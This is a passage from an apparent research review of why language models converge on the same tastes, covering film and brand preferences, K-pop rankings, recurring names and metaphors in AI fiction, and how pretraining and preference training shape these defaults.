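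The highest-ranked films were *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo*. The first two are acclaimed hits. *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2* ranked near the bottom, as did one obscure acclaimed film, the Brazilian *Twenty Years Later* (1984). The models were given only a title and a year, so they may not have identified the Brazilian film by its English name.

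In all four families, the larger model favoured obscure acclaimed films more strongly than the smaller one, by 7 to 17.5 percentage points. Small models may know too little about such films. If that is the whole explanation, size should hardly affect contests between acclaimed and unacclaimed hits, since even small models know both. This held at OpenAI and Mistral, where the win rate of acclaimed hits changed by less than one point. At Anthropic and Alibaba it rose by 11.5 and 8.5 points, so something besides knowledge of obscure films must change with size in those two families.

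### Separating fame from reputation

The three sets also differ in age, fame and user ratings, any of which could explain the models' choices. Jee and Shaw therefore ran regressions that predict a film's strength from its set while holding more and more of these factors constant. They measured strength as the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry score, in standard deviations within each model. The last column below shows the difference between the previous two columns.

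| Held constant | Obscure acclaimed films minus acclaimed hits | Unacclaimed hits minus acclaimed hits | Obscure acclaimed films minus unacclaimed hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.22 | −1.19 | +0.97 |
| Era | −0.14 | −1.14 | +1.00 |
| Era and IMDb votes | +0.64 | −0.80 | +1.44 |
| Era, IMDb votes and IMDb rating | +0.55 | −0.15 | +0.70 |

More famous films, as measured by vote count, tend to have greater strength, so the lead of obscure acclaimed films over unacclaimed hits grows from 1.00 to 1.44 when vote counts are held equal. About half of that lead disappears when user ratings are held equal too. Much of the apparent deference to critics is therefore a preference for films that IMDb users also rate highly, and user rating is the strongest single predictor in the full regression. However, these users aren't a cross-section of the public, since most people who rate *Pather Panchali*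 sought it out.

The remaining lead of 0.70 is the best evidence that critics' approval has a separate effect. All the factors together explain 54% of the variation in strength.

The change of sign in the first column of figures is harder to interpret. Without adjustment, obscure acclaimed films rank slightly below acclaimed hits, but at equal fame they rank well above them. The comparison is partly hypothetical, because the typical acclaimed hit has 47 times as many votes and few obscure films can come close to that. Jee and Shaw offer three readings:

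- **Prestige saturation.** Once critics have approved a film, commercial success adds nothing. This would explain why acclaimed hits have no advantage, but it predicts a difference near zero, not 0.55 in favour of the obscure films.
- **Training coverage.** Models have seen too little text about obscure films for their scores to reflect critics' full admiration. Adjusting for fame corrects this. The reading fits the effect of size at OpenAI and Mistral better than at Anthropic and Alibaba.
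- **Commercial discount.** Models mark a film down for having sold well, much as the people in Bryson's study of symbolic exclusion rejected music with low-status audiences. Jee and Shaw call this reading speculative.

If models mark films down for commercial success, the penalty must be mild, because acclaimed hits beat unacclaimed hits in 77% to 91% of contests and, before adjustment, do as well as obscure acclaimed films. Researchers could test for a penalty directly by asking models to rate each film separately, or by measuring how much hostility to commercial cinema the training text contains.

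The ranking also depends on the purpose of the question. It changed greatly when the four larger models were asked to recommend a film to a general audience. Jee and Shaw conclude that the models' preference for acclaimed films may not carry over into everyday recommendations. But someone who asks what is worth seeing this weekend hasn't said whether they want the best film or the one most people would enjoy, so the model has to infer which they mean.

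### Brands named and brands picked

Brand choices also change with the question. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product or service. He asked them to name a brand, to choose one and to recommend one, allowing only one name per answer. In a separate conversation, he asked for a recommendation without that limit, then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

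| Request | Answers matching the brand the same model usually named | Categories, out of 42, where the most common brand differed from the one named |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend freely, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

When the request changes, the models move away from the best-known brand together, mostly to the same replacement. The most common brand accounts for 76% of answers when models are asked to name one and still for 60% to 69% under the other requests. The shift occurs at all 12 companies with at least three models in the panel. It is much larger than sampling noise, since two halves of the naming answers always had the same leading brand.

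Parikh describes the brands the models picked as mostly niche and specialist, and sorts many of them into loose groups. The first three rows below follow his groups, and the last row lists changes that fit none of them.

| Kind of brand picked | Change from the named to the picked brand |
|---|---|
| Specialist or enthusiast | Nike to Brooks (running shoes), Heineken to Sierra Nevada (beer), Starbucks to Stumptown (coffee) |
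| Independent or privacy-minded | Google to DuckDuckGo (search), WhatsApp to Signal (messaging), Chrome to Firefox (browsers) |
| Value or premium, chosen for quality | Walmart to Aldi (supermarkets), Rolex to Seiko (watches), Chanel to Hermès (luxury) |
| Other large companies | Dell to Apple (laptops), Canon to Sony (cameras), Tesla to Hyundai (electric cars), Verizon to T-Mobile (mobile carriers) |

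Most of the picked brands are ones a buyer's guide or a knowledgeable friend might suggest. "Niche" is too strong a word for them, since at least ten of the 26 belong to very large companies, and in the other 16 categories the models kept the brand they had named. Price does not explain the picks either, because Seiko is much cheaper than Rolex, while Hermès is at least as expensive as Chanel.

Some changes have little to do with taste. Chase replaces Visa among credit cards, perhaps because banks, not Visa, issue the cards. Claude replaces Siri as the leading AI assistant partly because Anthropic's own models recommend Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. This favouritism doesn't extend to other products. Google's models recommend Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models do.

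The models' treatment of market leaders looks more like demotion than symbolic exclusion. The brand a model usually names appears in 83% of its recommendation lists. When it appears, it is listed first 60% of the time, but the model picks it only 37% of the time, slightly more often than a random draw from the list would (30%).

In a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 categories but never used it. It moved away from the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the panel had done so. Parikh traces much of the shift in open models to preference optimization.

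The study has no human comparison, so it is unknown whether a hundred people would agree on Brooks as often as the models do. Like the models, people would name Nike and then recommend something else, since recommending a brand calls for judgement rather than just memory.

### Albums, songs and music videos

In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a language model for the single best album, 50 times at each of three temperatures. It answered *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% to 90% of runs and *Abbey Road* in the rest. Both albums are critics' favourites that sold in enormous numbers. When the prompt mentioned that the user liked Eminem, the model answered *The Dark Side of the Moon* every time. But when an open question produced ranked lists, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* usually came first, so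 the model's default depended on how the question was asked.

A model that answers from a title can repeat a work's reputation without having heard or seen it. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, therefore played models 373 songs and showed them 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups, without giving titles or sales figures. The models heard the songs without video and saw the videos without sound. They compared two works by the same group at a time and judged each pair five times in each order.

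Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which shows how closely several judges' rankings match. Suppose m judges each rank n items. For each item, add up the ranks it received, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every item has the same total. If two models rank three videos 1, 2, 3 and a third ranks them 2, 1, 3, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, with an average of 6. S is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

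Random rankings by m judges produce an average W of 1/m, so a given W indicates less agreement when there are few judges. The average correlation between pairs of judges, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), allows a fairer comparison between groups of different sizes.

| | Songs | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Model configurations | 6, from 2 families | 28, from 5 families |
| W for the 14 groups | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.47 to 0.77 |
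| Average W if rankings were random | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average correlation between two configurations | −0.04 to 0.31 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

The contrast between songs and videos is sharper by this measure than by W. For some groups, the models agreed about songs no more than they would by chance. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni disagreed with all the other configurations, but even without it the average correlation for songs is only 0.27. The models may have different musical preferences, or they may get too little information from a song to judge it consistently.

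The range of models is narrow. All the audio results come from two developers' models, and 24 of the 28 video configurations are from the Qwen and InternVL families, often different sizes of one model or the same model with reasoning on and off. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Strong correlations also appeared between separately developed families, so the models' close relation isn't the only reason they agree on videos.

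The rankings also don't show what the models would favour without guidance, because the instructions cast the model as both an experienced critic and a devoted fan of the group, and told it to judge choreography, camera work, styling, editing and production value. Models that apply the same checklist should agree to some extent, but a checklist doesn't guarantee agreement. The models agreed only weakly on songs, even though they had a checklist covering melody, vocals, production and arrangement.

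Audio models' rankings of songs were almost unrelated to video models' rankings of the songs' videos, with an average correlation of 0.06 across all pairs of an audio and a video model. For example, TWICE's "More & More" had the top-ranked video but was tenth as a song, and the video for the top-ranked song, "YES or YES", came twentieth. For the three groups with usable records, video rankings correlated with YouTube views about a week after release at 0.66 (aespa), 0.41 (TWICE) and 0.36 (IVE), though only aespa's correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Expensive production could explain these correlations by raising both a video's ranking and its views.

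### Recurring names, images and phrases in AI fiction

Models also reveal preferences in the fiction they write. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories in response to requests as plain as "Write a story". At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Other stock characters included clockmakers, librarians and bakers, and many of the stories have an old-fashioned village setting.

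Published fiction does not show these patterns. "Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021. Hamilton and Mimno used small models and very short requests, which make defaults most likely, but they report similar behaviour with larger models and more complex prompts.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) extended the count of names to 20 models and four languages. Two characters drawn at random from one model's output shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, as often as if the model used about 14 names equally. Banning the most frequent names made other names frequent instead, so the narrowness doesn't depend on particular names such as Elias or Elara.

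Models also reuse phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier research that found "a shimmer of light", "profoundly" and sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" far more often in models' writing than in people's. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), Massaro compared about eight million words and punctuation marks written by various models with the same amount written by people. The ratio of different four-word sequences to all four-word sequences was 0.69 for the models and 0.89 for the people. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and the people 870 times. Some of this gap could come from the prompts, if several models answered the same ones.

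Critics say that models also reuse a small set of images, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and often give abstract things a physical form, such as laughter in a jar or grief folded into a drawer. These habits have been observed but not yet measured. Some argue that they are easy effects that impress readers at first but become tiresome with repetition.

Models also seem to prefer model-written text more than people do. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which models and people chose between human-written and model-written texts. Five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The reanalysis found no clear sign that each model favours its own writing in particular, so the models share this preference with one another.

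### Whether the taste is educated and critic-led

The label "educated, critic-led taste" fits the film study best of these results. The models favour films that critics admire, even when the films compared are equally famous and have equal user ratings. Jee and Shaw cite survey research showing that art-house audiences consist disproportionately of professionals and graduates, who probably also write most of the reviews, syllabuses and scholarship on such films. It is therefore plausible that the models' preferences resemble educated taste, but this is an inference, because nobody has given the same pairs of films to people with different levels of education.

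"Critic-led" describes the brand choices better than "educated". Brooks, Signal and Seiko are choices that reviewers and enthusiasts tend to defend, but it would be hard to call T-Mobile, Hyundai or Chick-fil-A (the fast-food pick) graduates' choices without data on who buys from them. The favourite albums are as popular as they are acclaimed. The K-pop video choices can't be used to test the "critic-led" label, because the prompt told the models to act as critics.

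The label doesn't fit the fiction that models write. Models choose *Pather Panchali* over *Cars 2*, as a critic would, but their own stories are full of devices that critics complain about. Knowing which works critics praise is a different skill from writing something they would praise. A person with a literary education might also struggle to write a good story, but would be unlikely to reuse one setting, such as a lighthouse, as often as models do.

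Forced choices are also weak evidence of taste because they produce consistent preferences even when taste is barely involved. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, first names and invented cities, using 50 versions of the same question. All five preferred the larger number, in 70% to 79% of comparisons. They also favoured names popular for babies in 2020 and disfavoured names from 1960. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger number 79% of the time, whereas in the film study it chose the obscure acclaimed film over the unacclaimed hit 65.6% of the time. The two designs differ too much to compare strictly, but a stable majority is not enough to show that a model has anything like a person's taste.

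Small changes in wording and order also affected the answers. When asked which item it would "put first", the model mostly chose the one that came first alphabetically. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first in the prompt 82% of the time. Jee and Shaw randomised the order of their films, so a habit of choosing the first option could not have created the preference for acclaimed films. If this habit extends to films, it would have pulled the win rates towards 50% and made the preference look weaker than it is.

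A forced choice can therefore show that models lean towards one kind of item, and an outside measure such as critics' rankings can help explain why. But forced choices don't show how often models would express that preference in ordinary use. When Parikh asked models directly which brand they would pick, without requiring a single name, 58% of the replies named no brand.

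## What training on shared text contributes

Models from competing companies may agree on films, brands and metaphors because they learned from much the same text. If so, they acquire the same associations during pretraining, before anyone trains them to act as assistants.

### How much text the models have in common

The best public records of pretraining data come from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the data for its OLMo models. The figures below are from *Dolma* (2024), *OLMo* (2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

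| Corpus | Total tokens | Web pages | Encyclopedic text, mainly Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (2024) | about 3 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 3.7 billion |
| OLMo 2 mix (2025) | 3.9 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 3.7 billion |
| Dolma 3 mix (2025) | about 6 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 2.5 billion |

Most of the web text comes from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has copied public websites since 2008. Academic papers, computer code and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg make up much of the rest. Wikipedia accounts for about 0.1% of the tokens or less, but it could still affect what a model learns about an obscure film that few other pages discuss.

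Developers also reuse finished collections. For OLMo 2, the institute took its web text from a corpus called DCLM and its encyclopedic text from Dolma. According to *Olmo 3*, the newest mix uses mostly the same types of sources as other open recipes. But two developers can start from the same crawl and keep different pages. The institute collected 9.67 billion web documents for Dolma 3 and used 3.15 billion in the main mix.

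Much less is known about the training data of commercial models. *OLMo* notes that developers often don't release their pretraining data, even for models that anyone can download, and describe it in too little detail for others to reproduce it. The makers of image models have become more secretive. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that Stability AI named the datasets behind its early models but described those behind a 2024 model only as "a wide variety of data". Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many pages OpenAI's corpus shares with Google's or Alibaba's, or compare how much of each corpus is in English, Chinese or Hindi. Dolma's developers kept only English text, so their corpus reveals little about the training data of assistants that work in dozens of languages.

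### Favourite metaphors before assistant training

If shared text causes shared defaults, base models should already have them. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for such defaults in metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They had already found that four open models gave very similar answers straight after supervised fine-tuning, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.81, and that later training stages raised it by at most about 0.1. Fine-tuning had either created this similarity or exposed something already present in the base model.

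To find out, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary requests and answers that involved no metaphors. They added 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]" on other topics, avoiding images that might influence the result. These could teach the model what a metaphor should look like, but not what to compare time to. The researchers then sampled 100 metaphors per topic and counted the images, which avoids the dispute over embedding thresholds.

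The model still favoured certain images. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope varied more, and the most common was a compass. Across the five topics, the most common image accounted for an average of 39% of answers. Because Claude wrote the 30 examples, the model could have picked up some of an assistant's style from them, though not the images themselves.

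Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor about each of the five topics, using the same wording in the request as in the later test. They trained the model separately with different kinds of image:

- **The existing favourite.** After one example, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic.
- **The sixth most common image.** It reached only 1% to 12%.
- **A food image.** The examples compared time to a sandwich, language to a potluck and doubt to a piece of sushi left out too long. The model did not pick up any of them and mostly kept its old favourites.

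The food images failed even though the model saw the sandwich sentence in each of 14 passes over the training data. They also failed when the researchers updated all the model's parameters instead of training only a small add-on.

But five to seven copies of the sentence in the training data were enough to instill the sandwich image. The river image needed only one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which is too strong given this result. Seven copies are less than 1% of a set of about a thousand examples, and a stock phrase could recur many times in the far larger sets used for commercial fine-tuning. The experiment does show that a familiar image takes far fewer copies to instill than an implausible one.

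### What base models write when prompted

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, without any fine-tuning, by having them continue sentences such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The continuations varied widely, and one compared time to a rubber band. They varied less when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might. The table shows each model's most common image with that opening.

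| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three base models share a favourite image for doubt and another for language, and their images for hope are closely related. They don't all share one for time or for nostalgia. This is good evidence that each model has favourites before assistant training, but more mixed evidence that different models have the same ones.

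A model's favourite metaphor can also change after pretraining. OLMo 3's base model preferred to compare time to a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its fine-tuned versions all compare time to a river. Llama's favourite metaphor for language changed from a bridge to a map after the researchers fine-tuned the model themselves. Pretraining seems to make a few metaphors likely, and later training affects which one the model favours.

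The prompt affects how varied a base model's answers are. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, Llama compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. With three less conventional examples, that figure fell to 29%, and the remaining answers used 26 different images. A list of clichés is likely to continue with another cliché, and a base model reproduces that pattern. Assistants may converge partly because the format of a helpful answer leads them to write in the same conventional way.

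Some of the convergence in base models may come from older assistants rather than directly from human writing. Recent web pages contain many answers written by earlier assistants, for which "Sure! Happy to help." is a typical opening. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining included more of this text. Testing a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common would help separate the two sources.

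### Why frequency is not enough

In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining corpus does not predict the favourite on its own. This is a reason to doubt the simplest version of the shared-text explanation, that models favour whatever appears most often in their training text. The film study gives another, since models often chose obscure acclaimed films over far more visible hits.

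Pretraining can still be responsible, because it teaches a model which words follow a given context, not just which words are common. Suppose a small corpus has 900 sentences about Chrome, 100 of which recommend it, and 300 sentences about Firefox, 200 of which recommend it. Chrome is three times as common overall, but Firefox is twice as likely to follow "I recommend".

Parikh found this kind of difference in real base models. The base model of Tülu 3 completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox 13 times out of 20, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome 10 times out of 20. He repeated the comparison for 16 kinds of product where finished assistants name one brand and recommend another. Wording the sentence as advice made the recommended brand more likely for 7 to 10 of the 16, depending on the base model, and less likely for at most one.

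When a base model had to name a brand, its second choice matched the assistants' pick in only 2 or 3 of 26 categories, so the assistants aren't simply picking the second most famous brand either. Specialist brands such as Brooks seem to be particularly associated with advice, perhaps because buyer's guides and enthusiasts' forums mention them so often. Nobody has yet traced these associations to specific pages.

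They are also fairly weak at this stage. When choosing from a short list, base models preferred the assistants' pick to the better-known brand 54% to 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. For everyday categories, their answers barely changed between "choose" and "name". Asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3's smaller base model gave ketchup a probability of 72% and pesto 5%, although finished assistants usually choose pesto. Pretraining alone doesn't explain the preference for pesto, so later stages must contribute a good deal.

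### Whether models agree because they describe the same world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. If the hypothesis is right, models would agree for much the same reason that independent thermometers do, because they reflect the same reality rather than because they copied each other.

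The hypothesis concerns representations, the vectors that a model computes internally for each input. Two models can use completely different numbers and still place the same items near each other. Huh and colleagues measured this by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in both models:

score for item i = (number of neighbours the two models share) / k.

If two models each list the ten images closest to a photograph of a dog and three images appear on both lists, their similarity score is 0.3. The comparison between image models and language models used pictures and their captions. More capable language models agreed more closely with image models.

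Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. Certain learning methods then place items a and b so that their similarity equals, up to a constant,

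log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, the value is log 4. The events behind the pictures and the captions are the same, so these probabilities are the same too, and both models arrive at the same arrangement. Colours offer a real example. Models trained on text alone place colour words in roughly the arrangement that human vision would suggest.

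This argument is harder to apply to taste. The text near a film's title is mostly what people have written about the film, so an accurate statistical model would reproduce the opinions of the people who write about it. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately rather than lose them. So on matters of taste, the hypothesis predicts much the same thing as the shared-text explanation.

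The evidence for convergence is also disputed. The highest agreement between language and image models in the original study was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high. They used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. With so many candidates, an image model might match a car to others in the same pose while a language model matches it to others of the same make. The two kinds of model still agreed on broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues say is "expected from overlapping internet data".

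Some measures also show agreement where there is none. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairs to measure how unrelated data would score, and found that larger models scored higher by chance. They rescaled every score so that this chance level counts as zero. If shuffled data reach 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement showed little sign of convergence, but agreement about near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that some large-scale structure also remains after the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such disagreements to researchers using different standards of alignment.

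Models can have similar representations without learning from the same data or the same reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had more similar representations (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), because they share the same basic design. It also found that the similarity in how models represented their inputs did not extend to how they reasoned about them. Similar representations therefore may not produce shared defaults, which are agreements about what to answer. For example, two models could both represent oak and elm as similar and still name different trees when asked for one.

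### Images that people find beautiful

*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) is the most direct attempt to extend the hypothesis to taste. Rusnak measured how closely image models agreed on the nearest neighbours of photographs that people had rated for visual appeal. He compared DINOv2 with four other models, and in every comparison agreement was higher for photographs with high ratings than for those with low or middling ones. He concludes that beauty has an objective basis in the world, although people perceive it subjectively.

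The criticisms of the platonic hypothesis do little to weaken his measurements. He compared image models with one another, and Koepke and colleagues found that such pairs keep much of their agreement in very large collections. He also measured near-neighbour agreement, the kind that survived the correction for chance. It is harder to tell whether the pattern comes from beauty itself or from a culture that the models and raters share.

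Rusnak's first answer is that the pattern also appears in Chinese CLIP, which he describes as trained almost entirely on data from China. That description is misleading. In *Chinese CLIP*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) explain that they started the image part of their model from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, another model in Rusnak's comparison. Of the roughly 200 million training pairs, 108 million came from the Chinese-language portion of LAION-5B, a dataset extracted from Common Crawl. They also added translated English datasets. Chinese CLIP did learn from many Chinese images and captions, but it shares too much with the other models to count as independent evidence.

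His second answer is that two of the models, DINOv2 and VICReg, learned from images without captions, so their training included no statements about what is beautiful. But people had already chosen which photographs to take, keep and upload. Rusnak concedes that this filters online images by aesthetic quality, and even treats it as one way models learn about beauty. If photographers share conventions about light, framing and subject, a model can learn those conventions from the images alone.

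Ratings can favour one culture too. Taylor and colleagues audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that helps developers select attractive images for training. It learned mainly from the scores of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. When they ran it on the collection of New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, 483 of 2,289 European paintings scored 6 or higher, but none of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. This may be partly because the program scores flat pictures higher than objects, but Japanese and Western artists also did best among the paintings and photographs. Rusnak used human ratings rather than this program, but the audit shows how a score for "beauty" can depend on who supplied the examples.

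Rusnak's best evidence against a purely Western explanation is a second test, which combined the earlier photographs with mostly Asian artworks rated by Chinese people. Agreement was again higher for the images with better ratings, but the combined result doesn't show how strong the pattern is for the artworks alone.

He also checked whether the beautiful images were more familiar to the models. They were less similar to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, than the low-rated images were. This makes familiarity a less likely explanation for VICReg, which learned only from ImageNet, but it is weaker evidence about the other models, which learned from other collections.

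Attractive images may also be easier to match because they tend to have one clear subject. Rusnak found that models agree more when a collection contains fewer kinds of object, so he allowed only one image per kind in the second test. He identified the subjects with a program trained on photographs, which may have mislabelled many of the paintings. The control also doesn't remove differences in sharpness or composition, which could make an image both more attractive and easier to match.

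A stronger test would use models trained on separate image collections from different cultures, with ratings from each culture. Even if the pattern held there, it would show which images models treat as similar, not which ones they prefer.

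## What fine-tuning and preference training contribute

After pretraining, a model favours certain answers, many of them only weakly. Later training can strengthen these preferences or replace them with new ones. Researchers have a fairly good theory of how preferences strengthen, but they know much less about how new ones arise.

### How a liking for familiar text narrows answers

People tend to like what is familiar, and to think text is truer and better when it is easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who rate models' answers therefore favour conventional ones. The paper calls this typicality bias and calculates how preference optimization magnifies it.

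They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the base model. If raters reward both quality and familiarity, the reward for answer y is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y),

where r_true(y) is the answer's real quality, p(y) is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Preference optimization multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the drift penalty. Since exp((α/β) log p) equals p^(α/β), the trained model's probabilities are

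p*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The trained distribution is then the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. The cubes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 64, 27, 8 and 1, which add up to 100. The trained model therefore tells the first joke 64% of the time and the last one 1%. Training raises the chance that two answers match from 30% to 49%.

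Whether this kind of sharpening makes competing models agree depends on whether pretraining gave them the same favourite. If a rival's base model has the same favourite joke, a higher power pushes the chance of a match towards 100%. If the rival prefers the second joke to the first (30%, 40%, 20%, 10%), the chance of a match rises from 29% to 35% at power 3, but falls towards zero at higher powers as each model settles on its own favourite.

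To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But the clearer of two equally correct answers may be both more probable and more helpful, and the estimate would count that as bias. Zhang and colleagues also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimates can't be put into the exponent to predict how much a real model will narrow.

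Preference data also can't account for the whole loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 write poems, and scored diversity by average embedding distance. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) 20.8%, and the version after direct preference optimization (DPO) 10.8%. About 70% of the fall came before any training on preference pairs. Narrowing isn't universal, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for some combinations of model and dataset, answers vary more than the texts the model is supposed to match.

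### When a new answer becomes the favourite

Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so typicality bias alone can't explain why a model's most likely answer would change. In the formula, a less likely answer can overtake a more likely one only if its true reward is higher, and typicality bias increases the difference required. When OLMo 3 7B chose a sauce, it started at 72% ketchup and 5% pesto. For pesto to overtake ketchup, its true reward would have to be higher by more than (α + β) · ln(72/5), or about 2.7(α + β).

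Pesto overtook all the same. Its probability was 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, by which time ketchup had fallen to 6%.

At each stage, Parikh gave the model a list of three brands: the one that models usually name, the one they usually pick, and a third that they also recommend. He asked "Which one would you pick?", began the reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability of each brand coming next, with the list in both orders. The table shows the picked brand's share of the combined probability of the picked and named brands, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ.

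| Pipeline | Base | After SFT | Change at DPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning after DPO changed these preferences little. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning went from 58% to 79% between its base and final versions, the only two that are public.

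Probabilities don't always match what a model writes. When Parikh had the models write out their picks from their own lists, the picked brand's share of OLMo 3 7B's answers barely changed at DPO (34% to 36%) and rose to 42% only with reinforcement learning. The other two models' shares did change at DPO. Pesto is also an extreme case. Across the 23 everyday categories where models choose one thing and name another, DPO multiplied the relative odds of the chosen answer by only about 1.5 in OLMo 3 7B and by 1.1 to 1.2 in the other two.

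The training data contain hardly any examples that could have taught models these picks. Parikh searched for requests that mentioned one of the 26 categories along with a word such as "recommend" or "best". In 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3, the picked brand was named first in three preferred answers and one rejected answer. The fine-tuning data, if anything, favoured the market leaders, which came first in 43 answers, compared with 8 for the picked brands. These examples alone would probably not shift a model from Nike to Brooks, though simple word searches can miss indirect associations.

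DPO also did more than promote brands that were already likely. Across all 42 categories, it raised a brand's probability in recommendations slightly more if the brand had been less likely under the base model. The correlations are weak, between −0.14 and −0.23, but they would be positive if DPO had simply sharpened the base model's preferences. Where the models as a group kept recommending the market leader, DPO did not reduce the leader's share. Something in the preference data seems to favour particular brands without naming them.

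### Whether AI judges supply the new favourites

Parikh suspects that brand preferences come from the models that decide which answers count as better. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models. For OLMo 3, language models judged half of the answer pairs. The other half needed no judge, because each pair contained an answer from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and one from a much smaller model, and the Qwen answer was always marked as better. If a judge keeps rewarding answers that sound considered and well informed, on subjects from programming to history, a model might learn to prefer brands that give the same impression.

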